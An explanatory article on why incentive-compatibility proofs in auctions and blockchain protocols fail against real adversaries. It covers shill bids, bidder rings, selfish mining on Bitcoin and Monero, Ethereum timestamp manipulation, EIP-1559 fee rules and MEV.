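# How often incentive-compatibility proofs fail when protocols meet real adversaries

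## What an incentive-compatibility proof states and what it assumes

Mechanism design is the field of economics and computer science that studies how to write rules for people who will act in their own interest. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' actions, such as bids or votes, into an outcome and payments. Examples include auctions, elections, online advertising markets and cryptocurrency protocols. A mechanism is incentive-compatible when following its rules is each participant's best choice within a stated model, and an incentive-compatibility proof establishes this mathematically. Designers of auctions and blockchain protocols have used such proofs, or looser claims resembling them, to argue that a system will work among strangers who do not trust one another. In some of those systems, people later profited by departing from the rules. The definition and one complete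 proof are enough to show how this can happen even when the proof is correct.

### The guarantee as an inequality

A participant's action set, written A below, is the list of things that the model allows the participant to do. In a sealed-bid auction A contains every amount that a bidder could write on the slip. Utility is a number for how good the result is for that participant. Auction theorists usually take it to be the value of what the participant receives minus the payment, as Singh and de Raaij do in *The VCG Mechanism* (2026), a set of Harvard lecture notes. Write t for the action that the rules prescribe, a for any action in A, and r for whatever everybody else does. The strong form of the guarantee is then:

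u(t, r) ≥ u(a, r) for every a in A and every r

In words, a participant who follows the rules ends up at least as well off as one who does anything else on the list, whatever the others do. An action with this property is a dominant strategy. *Mechanism Design Basics* (Goldner, 2023) defines it as a bid that maximises a bidder's utility "no matter what the other bidders do".

Many protocols offer a weaker guarantee than this. In a Nash equilibrium, the inequality has to hold only for the r in which everyone else follows the rules, so the guarantee can fail if some of them stop. Proofs that compare averages over the others' possible private values are weaker still.

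The proof's claim holds "for every a in A", so it covers only the actions in A. In Singh and de Raaij's definition, as is usual, a participant can only misreport a valuation. If A leaves out bribing a rival, the proof does not show whether bribery is profitable.

The meaning of "incentive compatibility" also varies between fields. *SoK: Tools for Game Theoretic Models of Security for Cryptocurrencies* (Azouvi and Hicks, 2019) describes a line of cryptographic work in which the term means only that people gain by taking part rather than staying out. Economists call that property individual rationality, which is different from having no reason to break the rules.

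### Vickrey's auction with three bidders

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analysed a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose Anna values the item at 10, Ben at 7 and Clara at 4. If all three bid truthfully, Anna wins, pays 7 and gains 3. Ben and Clara pay and gain nothing.

To prove that truthful bidding is optimal, take any bidder with value v, and let h be the highest bid among the others. The bidder either wins, pays h and gains v − h, or loses and gains 0. The bid determines which of these happens but does not affect the price a winner pays, so no bid can gain more than the larger of v − h and 0. A bid of v always gains that amount, because it wins when h is below v and loses when h is above v. (If h equals v, winning and losing are both worth 0.) Since this holds for every h, truthful bidding is a dominant strategy.

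With the numbers above, Anna faces an h of 7. Any bid over 7 wins at the same price, and any bid under 7 loses her the gain of 3. Ben faces an h of 10, so he could win only by paying 10 for something worth 7 to him. Clara would lose 6 in the same way. The proof fails in a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, because Anna would do better by bidding just over 7.

### A fake bid and a private agreement

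If the seller submits a bid of 9 under an invented name, Anna still wins but pays 9, so her gain falls to 1 and the seller collects 2 more.

The effect on the theorem depends on when the seller writes the fake bid. If the seller fixed it before opening any envelope, Anna's best choice is still to bid 10, because the inequality holds for every r, including invented bids. A blind fake bid works much like a reserve price, the minimum below which a seller keeps the item. Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden (2024) conclude in *Shill-Proof Auctions* that whether the two are equivalent depends on when the seller can act and what the seller knows by then. A seller who bids blind risks keeping the item, which would have happened here if Anna had valued it at 8. A seller who reads the bids first avoids that risk. Suppose this seller always inserts a bid one below the highest. Anna would then pay 9 if she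 bid 10, but only 7 if she bid 8, which would leave her a gain of 3. Truthful bidding is no longer optimal because her own bid now sets her price, and the proof assumes that it doesn't.

Anna cannot detect any of this because she learns only that she won and what she owes, and she would also have owed 9 if an honest fourth bidder had turned up. Akbarpour and Li (2020) say in *Credible Auctions* that such a deviation has an "innocent explanation". Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) note in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* that the seller can charge any price between the two highest bids without a bidder finding out.

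Standard theory assumes that the seller follows the rules and considers only cheating by bidders. Akbarpour and Li treated the seller as another player and found that, among revenue-maximising auctions in which only the winner pays, no sealed-bid format both makes truthful bidding dominant and leaves the seller without a profitable hidden deviation. The first-price auction leaves the seller without one, but truthful bidding is not dominant in it. That result assumes that all the bidders know the reserve price. When Banchio and colleagues gave the seller a private cost, the seller could quote each bidder a different reserve, and the revenue-maximising first-price auction no longer ruled out profitable hidden deviations.

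A private agreement between bidders can hurt the seller even when the seller is honest. Suppose Anna pays Ben, who would have bid 7, 1.50 to stay out of the auction. Anna bids 10 and Clara bids 4, so the price drops from 7 to 4. After paying Ben, Anna gains 4.50. Ben gets 1.50 instead of nothing, and the seller loses 3. This does not contradict the theorem. Ben earns zero from the auction itself whether he bids 7 or stays out, so bidding truthfully is still at least as good as staying out. He stays out because of Anna's payment, which is made outside the auction.

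Anna and Clara would gain nothing from a deal, because Ben's bid of 7 would still set the price. Graham and Marshall (1987) state the general rule in *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions*: a ring, or group of colluding bidders, profits only when it contains the two bidders with the highest values.

In a second-price auction, truthful bidding even helps to stop ring members from cheating each other. If Ben took the money and bid anyway, he would have to beat Anna's bid of 10 and could win only at a loss. In a first-price auction, Anna would want to bid just over 4, and Ben could cheat her by bidding 5. Marshall and Marx (2006) show in *Bidder collusion* that rings that cannot control their members' bids can eliminate all competition among members at second-price auctions but not at first-price ones.

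Graham and Marshall also describe how a ring can share its profit when the members do not know one another's values. An outside banker makes each member a fixed payment in advance, and the members then report their values to the banker. Only the member with the highest report makes a serious bid. If that member wins, he or she pays the banker the difference between the second-highest report in the ring and the auction price. For Anna and Ben the difference is 7 − 4 = 3, so Anna spends 7 in total, as she would have in an honest auction. The 3 that the seller lost goes towards the advance payments. Reporting truthfully to the banker is each member's best choice, because the ring is running its own Vickrey auction inside the seller's.

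### Five assumptions

Graham and Marshall remark that the truthful-bidding result is not robust once bidders can do something besides submit bids. The proof assumes that they can only submit bids, and the example contains four other assumptions.

1. *The action set is complete.* Participants can do only what the model lists. Anna's conversation with Ben was not on the list.
2. *Each player is one independent person.* Sybil identities are several accounts run by one person and counted by the mechanism as different people. With a single item they are useless to a bidder, since additional bids can only raise the price. With several items they can pay.
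3. *Payoffs come only from the game.* An outside payoff is a gain or loss from beyond the modelled game. Suppose that Ben has a bet elsewhere that pays 1 if the item sells for more than 8. Bidding 9 costs him nothing in the auction, because Anna outbids him, and it wins him the bet.
4. *There are no side payments.* A side payment passes between participants, or comes from an outsider, without entering the mechanism's accounts. Ben's 1.50 is one, and so is any bribe.
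5. *The operator and the network follow the rules.* The seller counts honestly, nobody reads the bids early, and every bid arrives.

These categories overlap. A bribe is a side payment and also an outside payoff to whoever takes it, and offering it is an action the modeller left out. The labels help identify which part of the model was false when something goes wrong.

Some designers write such conditions down. *SettleFL* (Liang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for paying people who help train a shared machine-learning model. It assumes that participants maximise their own reward under the protocol's payoffs and that no attacker can compromise the underlying blockchain. It explicitly sets aside collusion between the participants and the party that combines their work.

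Economics and computer security differ on the third assumption. Azouvi and Hicks point out that a game theorist's player pursues stated payoffs, while a security researcher's adversary wants to break the system for reasons the designer usually does not know. One can model the adversary as a player by assigning a large payoff to a successful attack, but someone then has to estimate that payoff, which may depend on markets that did not exist when the proof was written.

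### Five kinds of failure

A mechanism that comes with a proof can disappoint for quite unrelated reasons, and a count that lumped them together would mean little.

The theorem itself can be wrong, though this seems to be rare in auction theory. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) details a proof of Vickrey's theorem, with a main file of 185 lines, that was confirmed using *Isabelle*, a program that checks each logical step. Caminati, Kerber and colleagues (2013), in *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code*, knew of no well-known errors in hand-derived auction theorems, and reported that leading theorists worried more about theory being insufficient. There is a clearer case in matching theory, which studies assignments such as doctors to hospitals. Aygun and Sönmez (2013), in *Matching with Contracts*, found that several results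 in an influential 2005 model by Hatfield and Milgrom fail without a condition that the original analysis used but never stated. Those results were therefore wrong as written, which is a different problem from a stated condition that does not hold in practice.

AI systems now catch some of these errors before publication. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a project in which Claude proposed results and OpenAI's Codex tried to refute them. Codex found a small counterexample to a draft claim that a grading rule left students' incentives unchanged in every realised sample, and the claim was narrowed to one about averages. Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, presents 20 economics-and-computation papers that language models translated into Lean, another language for machine-checked proofs. A statement that passes is correct only "up to its assumed premises", and someone still has to confirm outside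 Lean that it matches the statement in the paper. Machine checking therefore removes most doubt about the derivation, but it does not test whether the assumptions hold in practice, such as the assumption that participants cannot communicate.

Software can also depart from a sound design, which Caminati and colleagues treat as a separate question. They first used Isabelle to prove that a Vickrey auction for several items gives exactly one outcome for every valid set of bids. They then had Isabelle generate executable code from the same definitions, which avoids the errors a programmer could make when translating them by hand. Their proof shows that the auction is well defined, but a separate proof is needed for truthful bidding.

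An assumption can be false in use even when the theorem is correct and the code has no faults. The fake bid and the ring are both examples. Graham and Marshall report that a retired auctioneer recalled never attending an auction without a ring in 40 years. This is an anecdote, but it casts doubt on treating "no side payments" as a harmless simplification. Komo and colleagues observe that much of auction theory leaves collusion and cheating sellers to enforcement outside the mechanism. Operators of some auctions discussed later exploited that gap.

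An auction can satisfy its incentive-compatibility guarantee and still raise no revenue. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends Vickrey's auction to several items by charging each winner the loss that their presence causes to the others, and truthful bidding remains dominant. Caminati and colleagues work through a case with two items, in which one bidder offers 2 for the pair and two others each offer 2 for a single item. The two single-item bidders win. Without either one of them, the remaining bidders could obtain a total value of 2, which is what they obtain anyway, so each winner pays zero. The seller gives both items away even though a losing bidder offered 2 for them. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (2006), list low or zero revenue among the design's weaknesses, along with collusion and the use of multiple identities. The guarantee also assumes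 that each bidder is one independent person. If that is false and one person controls both winning accounts, that person gets the pair for free even if it is worth only 1 to them, whereas a truthful bid of 1 for the pair would have lost.

Finally, a guarantee may be claimed rather than proved, meaning that designers assert it without deriving it as a theorem from stated assumptions. After a 1991 scandal over bidding by the bank Salomon Brothers, American reformers discussed selling Treasury debt at a uniform price, with every winner paying the same market-clearing amount. The economist Merton Miller told the *New York Times*, "You just bid what you think it's worth." Milton Friedman argued along the same lines, and a 1992 report by the Treasury and two other agencies adopted his view. Ausubel and Cramton (1998), in *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions*, call this reasoning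 the "uniform-price auction fallacy".

Vickrey noted in 1961 that truthful bidding does not carry over to uniform-price auctions, where every winner pays the highest losing bid, when bidders want several units. For example, suppose two identical units are for sale. Anna would pay 10 for one unit and 7 for a second, and Clara would pay 4 for one. If Anna bids truthfully, she wins both at 4 each and gains 17 − 8 = 9. If she bids for only one unit, she and Clara win one each, no losing bid remains, the price is zero, and Anna gains 10. She does better by hiding part of her demand, and the second unit goes to someone who values it less. Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014) show that such shading generically gives units to the wrong bidders, both under uniform pricing and when winners pay their own bids.

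### Blockchain basics

Most of the other mechanisms discussed below run on blockchains. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, kept on many computers, to which participants add one batch, or block, at a time. In Bitcoin, miners compete to solve a computational puzzle, and the winner adds the next block and collects a reward. Other systems, including Ethereum, use validators, who deposit money as a bond and take turns according to the protocol's rules. A block producer is the miner or validator who chooses which transactions enter the next block and in what order. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that can hold and pay out money without anyone's approval, so its code determines who gets what, even if it differs from the designers' paper. Tokens are units of value recorded on the blockchain; people trade them, and some carry votes. Opening an account costs next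 to nothing, so one person can easily create many Sybil identities. Bitcoin therefore ties influence over blocks to computing power instead of the number of accounts, and many blockchain votes count tokens for a similar reason. A flash loan is a loan without collateral that the borrower must take and repay within one blockchain transaction. If the repayment fails, the network cancels the whole transaction, including the loan. A person with almost no money can therefore control a very large sum during that transaction.

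## Bitcoin-style mining and selfish mining

### Nakamoto's argument

Bitcoin's designer, Satoshi Nakamoto, argued in 2008 that honest mining would pay best. An honest miner builds on the longest chain of blocks and publishes each new block at once. The miner keeps the reward for a block only if it stays in the chain that everyone ends up using. Sometimes two miners find blocks at nearly the same moment, and the chain splits into two branches of equal length. The other miners then work on whichever block reached them first. Once one branch gets longer, everyone switches to it, and the miner of the abandoned block loses the reward.

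In section 6 of the Bitcoin paper, Nakamoto imagined a greedy attacker with more computing power than all the honest miners together, who could use it to take back past payments or to earn new coins. Nakamoto argued that the attacker "ought to find it more profitable to play by the rules", because doing so would earn the attacker more new coins than everyone else combined, while fraud would undermine the attacker's own wealth.

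Nakamoto claimed this guarantee but did not prove it, since the argument does not list the actions open to a miner, define a payoff or derive an inequality. It compares only two uses of a majority and omits at least one other. *Undetectable Selfish Mining* (Bahrani and Weinberg, 2023) explains that a majority miner can ignore every block that others find and build only on its own. Its branch eventually outgrows the rest, and the miner collects all the rewards without taking back any payments.

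For several years people nevertheless assumed that honesty was the best policy for anyone with less than half of the computing power.

### Withholding a found block

*Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) showed that this assumption was false. Earlier reasoning had not considered that a miner could keep a newly found block secret for a while. Other miners then keep working on the old chain, and their work is wasted if the secret branch is longer when its owner publishes it. Eyal and Sirer called this selfish mining. They analysed it for a mining pool, a group of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards, and treated the pool as a single player.

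A simplified case shows where the profit comes from. Suppose a pool has 20% of the computing power and wins every tie. Of the next 100 blocks, it finds 20 and the others find 80. If it uses each of its blocks to displace one of theirs, the chain keeps 60 of their blocks and all 20 of the pool's, so the pool has 25% of the chain. The pool earns no extra coins at first, because it still has only 20 blocks. But Bitcoin regularly adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle so that the chain grows by one block every ten minutes on average. After the puzzle becomes easier, the pool earns 25 of every 100 rewards instead of 20.

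Real pools do not win every tie, and a pool with only one secret block can lose it. If a rival publishes a competing block, the pool must publish too, and the outcome depends on which block the honest miners choose to build on. Eyal and Sirer write γ for the share of honest miners who build on the pool's block in such a tie. For a pool with less than half of the total computing power, their strategy beats honest mining when the pool's share α satisfies

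α > (1 − γ) / (3 − 2γ)

If no honest miners mine on the pool's branch, γ is 0 and the threshold is 1/3. If half of them do, γ is 1/2 and the threshold is 1/4. At γ = 1 the threshold is zero, so a pool of any size would profit from selfish mining.

Under Eyal and Sirer's revenue formula with γ = 0, a selfish-mining pool with 40% of the computing power would receive about 48% of the rewards. A pool with 25%, which is below the threshold, would receive only about 20% and would do better to mine honestly.

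Eyal and Sirer concluded that, above the threshold, each member's income rises as the pool grows, so rational miners should keep joining until the pool has a majority and controls the currency. They argued that a well-connected pool could push γ close to 1 under the rules of the time, and noted that some pools already had more than a quarter of Bitcoin's computing power. They proposed that miners choose at random between tied branches, which would set γ to 1/2 and protect the system against pools with less than a quarter of the computing power, though not against larger ones.

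### Theorems for small miners

Proofs show that honest mining is incentive-compatible, provided that no miner is too large. In *Blockchain Mining Games*, Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues (2016) modelled mining as a game in which each miner tries to maximize its share of the blocks in the final chain. They assumed that all miners but one are honest and asked when the remaining miner gains by deviating.

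Letting miners withhold blocks lowers the share of computing power at which a miner gains by deviating from about 42% to about a third. In the version of the game where miners must publish immediately but may choose which block to build on, honest mining is a Nash equilibrium if no miner has more than 36.1% of the computing power, and a miner with more than 45.5% will always deviate. Numerical experiments put the actual cutoff near 42%. In the version where miners may also withhold blocks, Kiayias and colleagues could prove honesty optimal only up to 30.8%. The true limit is not much higher, since Bahrani and Weinberg report that Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar found an improved form of selfish mining that is profitable from about 32.9%, even for a miner with a poor network connection.

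These results also rely on simplifications. In the version with withholding, a miner who hides a block must still announce having found it, which Kiayias and colleagues concede has no counterpart in practice. Their model also assumes that two miners never find blocks at the same time. In practice, the protocol also cannot keep miners small. Bahrani and Weinberg noted in 2023 that a single pool then held more than a third of Bitcoin's computing power. To be sure the condition held, someone would have to keep estimating the size and network connections of miners, who can operate under any number of names.

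Ethereum moved to proof of stake in 2022, replacing its miners with validators. One validator proposes each block and others vote on it. A proposer might still profit by building on an older block, so that the latest one drops out of the chain and its rewards become available again. *Incentive Compatibility of Ethereum's PoS Consensus Protocol* (Pavloff, Amoussou-Guenou and Tucci-Piergiovanni, 2024) shows that if messages always arrive on time, this opportunity never arises and following the rules is an equilibrium.

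Ethereum's protocol is not incentive-compatible just after a period of network delays. Votes may have gone missing, leaving a recent block with so little support that a proposer can profit by replacing it. Pavloff and colleagues proved that these opportunities run out and that nobody deviates after some round, so they call the protocol "eventually incentive-compatible". How many proposers deviate depends on a bonus that Ethereum temporarily adds to the weight of a new block that arrives on time. The bonus equals 40% of a round's votes, and at that level exactly one proposer deviates after a delay that creates an opportunity. If the bonus were 50% or more and voters also acted strategically, no proposer would deviate. The analysis covers neither bribery nor collusion between proposers and voters.

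### False timestamps on Ethereum

*Uncle Maker* (Yaish, Stern and Zohar, 2023) gave the first clear evidence that miners of a major currency had manipulated its rules for choosing blocks. While Ethereum still used mining, some of its miners put false times on their blocks, which is a different attack from selfish mining. Ethereum calculated the puzzle's difficulty partly from these timestamps, and a false one could give a miner the advantage when two blocks competed. The losing block became an "uncle", Ethereum's name for a valid block outside the main chain.

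According to Yaish and colleagues, F2Pool, the second-largest Ethereum pool, never mined a block whose timestamp was a multiple of nine seconds after the preceding block's. Ethereum's difficulty formula changed at those multiples, and an honest pool's blocks would have landed on them fairly often. Their absence is statistical evidence that F2Pool manipulated its timestamps, which it had done for two years before anyone noticed.

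The timestamp manipulation differs from selfish mining mainly in its risk. A selfish miner can lose a withheld block, whereas Yaish and colleagues proved that one form of the manipulation succeeds exactly as often as honest mining. A deviation that cannot lose money can appeal to miners of any size.

F2Pool's co-founder Chun Wang responded in August 2022, "we respect the *consensus* as is" (FXStreet, *F2Pool co-founder responds to allegations it's cheating the Ethereum PoW system*, 2022). Web3 Is Going Just Great, a website that chronicles cryptocurrency mishaps, took this as an apparent admission. Wang implied that exploiting the rules is different from breaking them, and Ethereum's software did accept the blocks. But an incentive-compatibility claim is about the behaviour that designers prescribe, so it fails if the software accepts other behaviour that is more profitable, whether or not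 anyone has cheated.

Evidence of selfish mining itself was weaker. Li, Campajola and Tessone (2024), in *Statistical detection of selfish mining in proof-of-work blockchain systems*, examined five currencies up to the end of 2020. An honest miner's chance of finding a block should not depend on who found the previous one, so they looked for miners who found two in a row more often than expected by chance. They flagged many miners in Bitcoin Cash and Monacoin, a small Japanese currency, and fewer in Ethereum. Monacoin had reportedly suffered a selfish mining attack in May 2018 that caused roughly $90,000 in damage.

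Li and colleagues acknowledge that slow networks can also produce such runs, although they tested against a model of network delay. Bahrani and Weinberg, discussing an earlier version of the work, add that runs also appear when miners merely favour their own blocks in accidental ties. The test flagged about half of the miners who had ever worked on Monacoin. It is hard to believe that so many were running the strategy, and some were probably flagged for innocent reasons.

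### Qubic's campaign on Monero

A much better documented case came in August 2025, when the blockchain network Qubic directed its miners at Monero, a privacy-focused currency. Qubic publicly described this as a "51% takeover" and a demonstration of selfish mining. Lee and Kim (2025) reconstructed the campaign in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*.

Monero conceals who receives a mining reward, so Lee and Kim had to work out which blocks were Qubic's. They ran their own Monero node from 29 September to 17 October, queried public nodes for earlier blocks, and recorded the instructions that Qubic's pool sent to its miners. They first labelled Qubic's blocks by a distinctive pattern in a data field. Of the 13,000 blocks they labelled, 12,989 were also on a list compiled by two members of the Monero community who had been monitoring Qubic's traffic. Qubic provided another check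 after each weekly cycle by releasing the "view keys" that reveal payments to its addresses. Some abandoned blocks may never have reached any node that Lee and Kim could query.

Their final count attributes 13,782 of 58,944 blocks to Qubic, an average share of 23.38%. Qubic's hourly share approached or exceeded 50% in a few short intervals, but its share did not reach 51% over any full day or week.

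Qubic still disrupted Monero. In quiet times, nearly all of Monero's abandoned branches were one block long. When Qubic was most active, longer ones became more common, so the network more often discarded several recent blocks at once.

Lee and Kim identified ten periods in which abandoned blocks were frequent enough to suggest sustained selfish mining. Qubic had an estimated 28.33% of the computing power in those periods, and honest mining would have earned it about that share of the rewards. Its blocks tended to reach other miners late, so γ was close to zero. At γ = 0, selfish mining is profitable only for a pool with more than a third of the computing power, and Eyal and Sirer's formula predicts that a pool of Qubic's size would get 24.56% of the accepted blocks. Qubic got 25.75%, slightly more than predicted but less than its share of the computing power.

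In two periods, Qubic had 34% to 35% of the computing power and obtained more than its share of accepted blocks. In another, it had 38% of the computing power but obtained only 28% of the blocks. Its miners had repeatedly produced two blocks on top of the same predecessor, so they were competing with each other. Lee and Kim suspect a coordination failure in the early days of the operation.

They also checked whether the profit arrived later. Monero adjusts its difficulty quickly, so a slowdown caused by selfish mining soon makes blocks easier to find. They estimated that this gave Qubic the equivalent of about 462 extra blocks between the ten periods, which was not enough to make up the shortfall. Over the periods and the gaps that followed them, Qubic had 11,045 blocks accepted, 4.0% fewer than the 11,505 expected from honest mining.

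The campaign also exposed a weakness in treating a pool as a single player. Selfish mining depends on secrecy, but a pool has to tell its miners what to work on, and Qubic's network was fairly open. Monero users reconstructed some hidden blocks from its traffic and tried to publish them before Qubic did. Qubic responded by encrypting its messages and later by leaving transactions out of the data it shared. Lee and Kim could not determine whether the Monero users' efforts changed which blocks won.

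### Why selfish mining has been so rare

Bahrani and Weinberg collected several explanations people in the field have offered for the lack of confirmed cases. One is that no pool has been large and well connected enough. This fits Qubic's losses, but it does not explain why nobody seems to have exploited the periods when one pool held over a third of Bitcoin's computing power. It is even less convincing for small currencies, where a third of the computing power is cheap. Another is that selfish mining takes difficult engineering work on specialised hardware, and a miner might earn more by putting that effort into something else.

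The timing of the profit probably matters too. In the example of the 20% pool, withholding brings in no extra coins until the difficulty falls. Lee and Kim point out that Bitcoin adjusts its difficulty only every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, so a selfish miner who loses some ties may earn less for that long. A model that measures success by a miner's long-run share of blocks leaves out this waiting period.

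Miners may also avoid selfish mining because it could lower the value of their coins. Selfish mining leaves a pattern of abandoned blocks that ordinary network delays do not explain, and if users noticed it, the price might fall. A miner could then gain coins and still lose money. Bahrani and Weinberg doubt that designers can rely on this deterrent. They proved that, in a simplified model, a large enough miner can profit while leaving a pattern that looks like ordinary delay. The Monero episode is another reason for doubt. Qubic announced what it was doing, yet Monero's price was only 1.0% lower on 17 October than on 1 August. This one episode is not conclusive, because nobody knows what the price would have done otherwise.

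Attacks may also be less rare than they seem. F2Pool manipulated a major cryptocurrency for two years without anyone noticing, although the false timestamps were all on public record.

Qubic's behaviour raises a different problem for the theory. With 28% of the computing power and γ near zero, a miner who cared only about mining rewards would have mined honestly. Qubic did not, and by its own account it had interests beyond Monero's rewards. It sold the Monero it mined and used the proceeds to buy back and destroy its own tokens and to pay bonuses to its miners. Lee and Kim suggest that the publicity may have been valuable in itself. They also mention attacks intended to profit from damage to a currency, though Monero's price shows no lasting damage. Qubic's shortfall was about 4% of what honest mining would have earned, so an outside payoff of that size would have covered it.

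It is unclear whether Qubic received even that much, since its own token lost 43.2% of its value over the same weeks. But the theorems about small miners don't apply to a miner who expects such a payoff, because they assume that miners care only about their share of the blocks. Nakamoto's informal argument did consider the attacker's other wealth, but it assumed that this wealth would lose value if the currency did, whereas Qubic was selling its Monero.

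## Ethereum's transaction fees and the profit from ordering transactions

Nakamoto never proved that honest mining pays best, but the rules that set Ethereum's transaction fees were supported by proofs when they took effect on 5 August 2021. The rules are called EIP-1559, after the number of the "Ethereum Improvement Proposal" that Ethereum's founder, Vitalik Buterin, and several colleagues put forward in 2019. In a community survey about the risks of the change, some respondents complained that nobody had published a formal specification or proof for others to check. The computer scientist Tim Roughgarden then supplied both. His theorems are correct, but they assume that block producers earn money only from fees, which was already untrue on Ethereum in 2019.

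### How EIP-1559 sets fees

Ethereum users pay per unit of gas, a measure of the computing work a transaction requires. They pay in ether, Ethereum's currency, and quote gas prices in gwei, or billionths of an ether. Until August 2021, users bid against each other in a first-price auction. Winners paid the block producer their full bids, so users had to guess what everyone else was bidding.

A Vickrey-style auction would remove the guessing, but only if the producer ran it honestly. In *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, Roughgarden (2021) gives the example of a block that fits three transactions, each paying the lowest included bid. If the top bids are 10, 8 and 3, an honest producer earns 3 × 3 = 9. A producer who replaces the third transaction with a fake one bidding 8 earns 2 × 8 = 16. This is the same tactic as the seller's fake bid in Anna's auction, and here the producer sees every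 bid before acting.

Under EIP-1559, the protocol instead posts a price, called the base fee, for each unit of gas. It calculates this fee from earlier blocks, charges it to every transaction in the new block, and burns (permanently destroys) the proceeds. Users can add a tip for the block producer, and they set a cap on the base fee and tip combined. *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (Roughgarden, 2020) gives an example with a base fee of 100 gwei. A user who offers a tip of 4 with a cap of 200 pays 104, of which the producer gets 4. A user who offers a tip of 10 with a cap of 105 pays 105, so the producer gets only 5.

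After each block, the protocol compares the block's size with a target and adjusts the base fee:

new base fee = old base fee × (1 + 1/8 × (size − target) / target)

A block can be up to twice the target size. A full block raises the base fee by 12.5%, and an empty one lowers it by 12.5%. If demand suddenly jumps, the base fee takes six full blocks in a row to double, or 72 seconds at one block every 12 seconds.

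The protocol has to burn the base fee to enforce the posted price. Suppose the producer kept a base fee of 100, and a user valued a transaction at only 60. The user could pay 100 on the blockchain and privately get 50 back from the producer. The user would gain 10 and the producer 50, and the base fee would no longer keep out transactions worth less than that. When the protocol burns the 100, the producer receives none of it to refund.

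### Roughgarden's three guarantees

The theorems deal separately with cheating by users, cheating by the block producer, and private deals between them. To keep the formulas short, suppose all transactions are the same size. Let v be what a place in the next block is worth to a user, b the user's bid (including the base fee), r the base fee, and k the producer's small cost of including one more transaction.

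For users, the theorem recommends the bid

b = min(r + k, v)

A user whose transaction is worth more than r + k should bid exactly r + k. Anyone else can bid their true value and will be left out of the block. This is a dominant strategy if the block has room for every transaction worth at least r + k and nobody bids more than their transaction is worth. Under those conditions, a user who bids more than r + k only pays more, and one who bids less loses their place in the block. When demand suddenly spikes, the block can't fit all these transactions, so users compete through tips, much as they did in the old first-price auction, until the base fee has risen enough for the remaining ones to fit.

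For the block producer, the profit from a block is

Σ (b − r − k) over real transactions − Σ (r + k) over fake ones

The base fee depends only on earlier blocks, so a fake transaction cannot raise what anyone else pays in the current block, and the producer must burn the base fee to include it. The producer therefore does best by following the rules, which are to insert no fakes and choose the real transactions that pay most. Roughgarden calls this incentive compatibility for "myopic" miners because the definition counts only their income from the current block.

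The third guarantee is that the mechanism is proof against off-chain agreements, in which users and the producer arrange side payments. Payments within the group cancel out, but burned money is lost to the group, so its joint gain is Σ (v − r − k) over the included transactions. If users bid their full values, or shade their bids in proportion to what they stand to gain, the rules already select the block that maximises this sum, so no private deal can make every member better off. The theorem proves that such a pattern of bidding exists, but not that users will adopt it during a demand spike, when they have no dominant bid.

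Roughgarden explicitly assumed that each transaction has a different owner, that all producers have the same cost k and users know it, and that users care only about getting into the current block. He also assumed that the order of transactions within the block does not affect anyone's payoff. He treated schemes that run over many blocks separately and less formally, and judged in 2020 that the obstacles to manipulating the base fee appeared as strong as those to long-run manipulation under the old auction.

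EIP-1559 seems to have worked for ordinary users. *Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (Azouvi, Goren and colleagues, 2023) cites an empirical study that found fees easier to estimate and delays shorter after the change.

### Maximal extractable value

The order of transactions matters to anyone trading on a decentralised exchange, where a smart contract carries out the trades. Suppose one trader offers to sell a token for 2 ether while another offers to buy it for 3. Anyone who notices can buy from the first and sell to the second within a single transaction, and keep 1 ether. If either offer is already taken, the transaction fails and the person loses only a fee. Both traders get the price they asked for, so this kind of arbitrage is harmless. But only the first person to make the trade profits, and the block producer decides who is first.

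Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019), in *Flash Boys 2.0*, named this source of income "miner extractable value" (MEV). The M now usually stands for "maximal", and the term covers any profit available from choosing, ordering or inserting transactions. They recorded nine months of Ethereum's network traffic and saw bots compete for this profit by repeatedly raising the fees they offered. In one contest in November 2018, someone had apparently mistyped an order and offered to buy tokens at ten times the market rate. Two bots sent a total of 85 bids in under 14 seconds. The winner first bid 25 gwei and made its winning bid of 134 gwei less than five seconds later. It collected about $267 and paid a fee of about $5.

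Daian and colleagues put the total profit at more than $6 million, counting only trades that guaranteed a profit within one transaction on the exchanges their software could read. They also warned that MEV threatened the security of the ledger as well as the fairness of trading, because a large enough profit in an old block could tempt miners to rewrite the chain to take it.

Other forms of MEV hurt users directly. In a sandwich attack, someone who sees a pending purchase buys first, lets the purchase push the price up, and sells straight afterwards. The victim pays more than they otherwise would have. According to *SoK: The Evolution of Maximal Extractable Value* (Mancino and Sevim, 2026), a trader using the name pmcgoohan described this on Reddit in August 2014, a year before Ethereum launched, and Buterin replied. Ethereum's designers thus knew about income from ordering long before Roughgarden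 proved his theorems. Roughgarden noted in 2021 that off-chain markets between users and miners were already common on Ethereum. His model left out income from ordering to isolate the incentives that fees create. This was a reasonable first step, but the resulting guarantee for producers covers only those without such income, who were already becoming rare.

### How much money is involved

Most estimates are lower bounds, because researchers can count only the strategies they know how to recognise. Arbitrage between a decentralised exchange and a company-run one such as Binance is the hardest to detect, since only half of the trade appears on the blockchain. In *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025) identified 7.2 million such trades on Ethereum between August 2023 and March 2025. They estimated the missing half from Binance's prices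 in the seconds around each trade, and concluded that 19 large trading operations had extracted $233.8 million. That averages only about $32 per trade, but three of the operations took roughly three-quarters of the total.

In *Where Does MEV Really Come From?*, Ladóczki, Rásonyi and Tapolcai (2026) studied one large trading pool over 17 days in September 2025. Arbitrage with outside exchanges accounted for about $2 million of the pool's $6.4 million in daily trading, sandwich attacks for about $90,000, and arbitrage entirely on the blockchain for about $45,000. Sandwich attacks made up a larger share of profit than of trading, at $414 of an estimated $2,030 a day, but the two profit figures come from different methods, so the ratio is rough.

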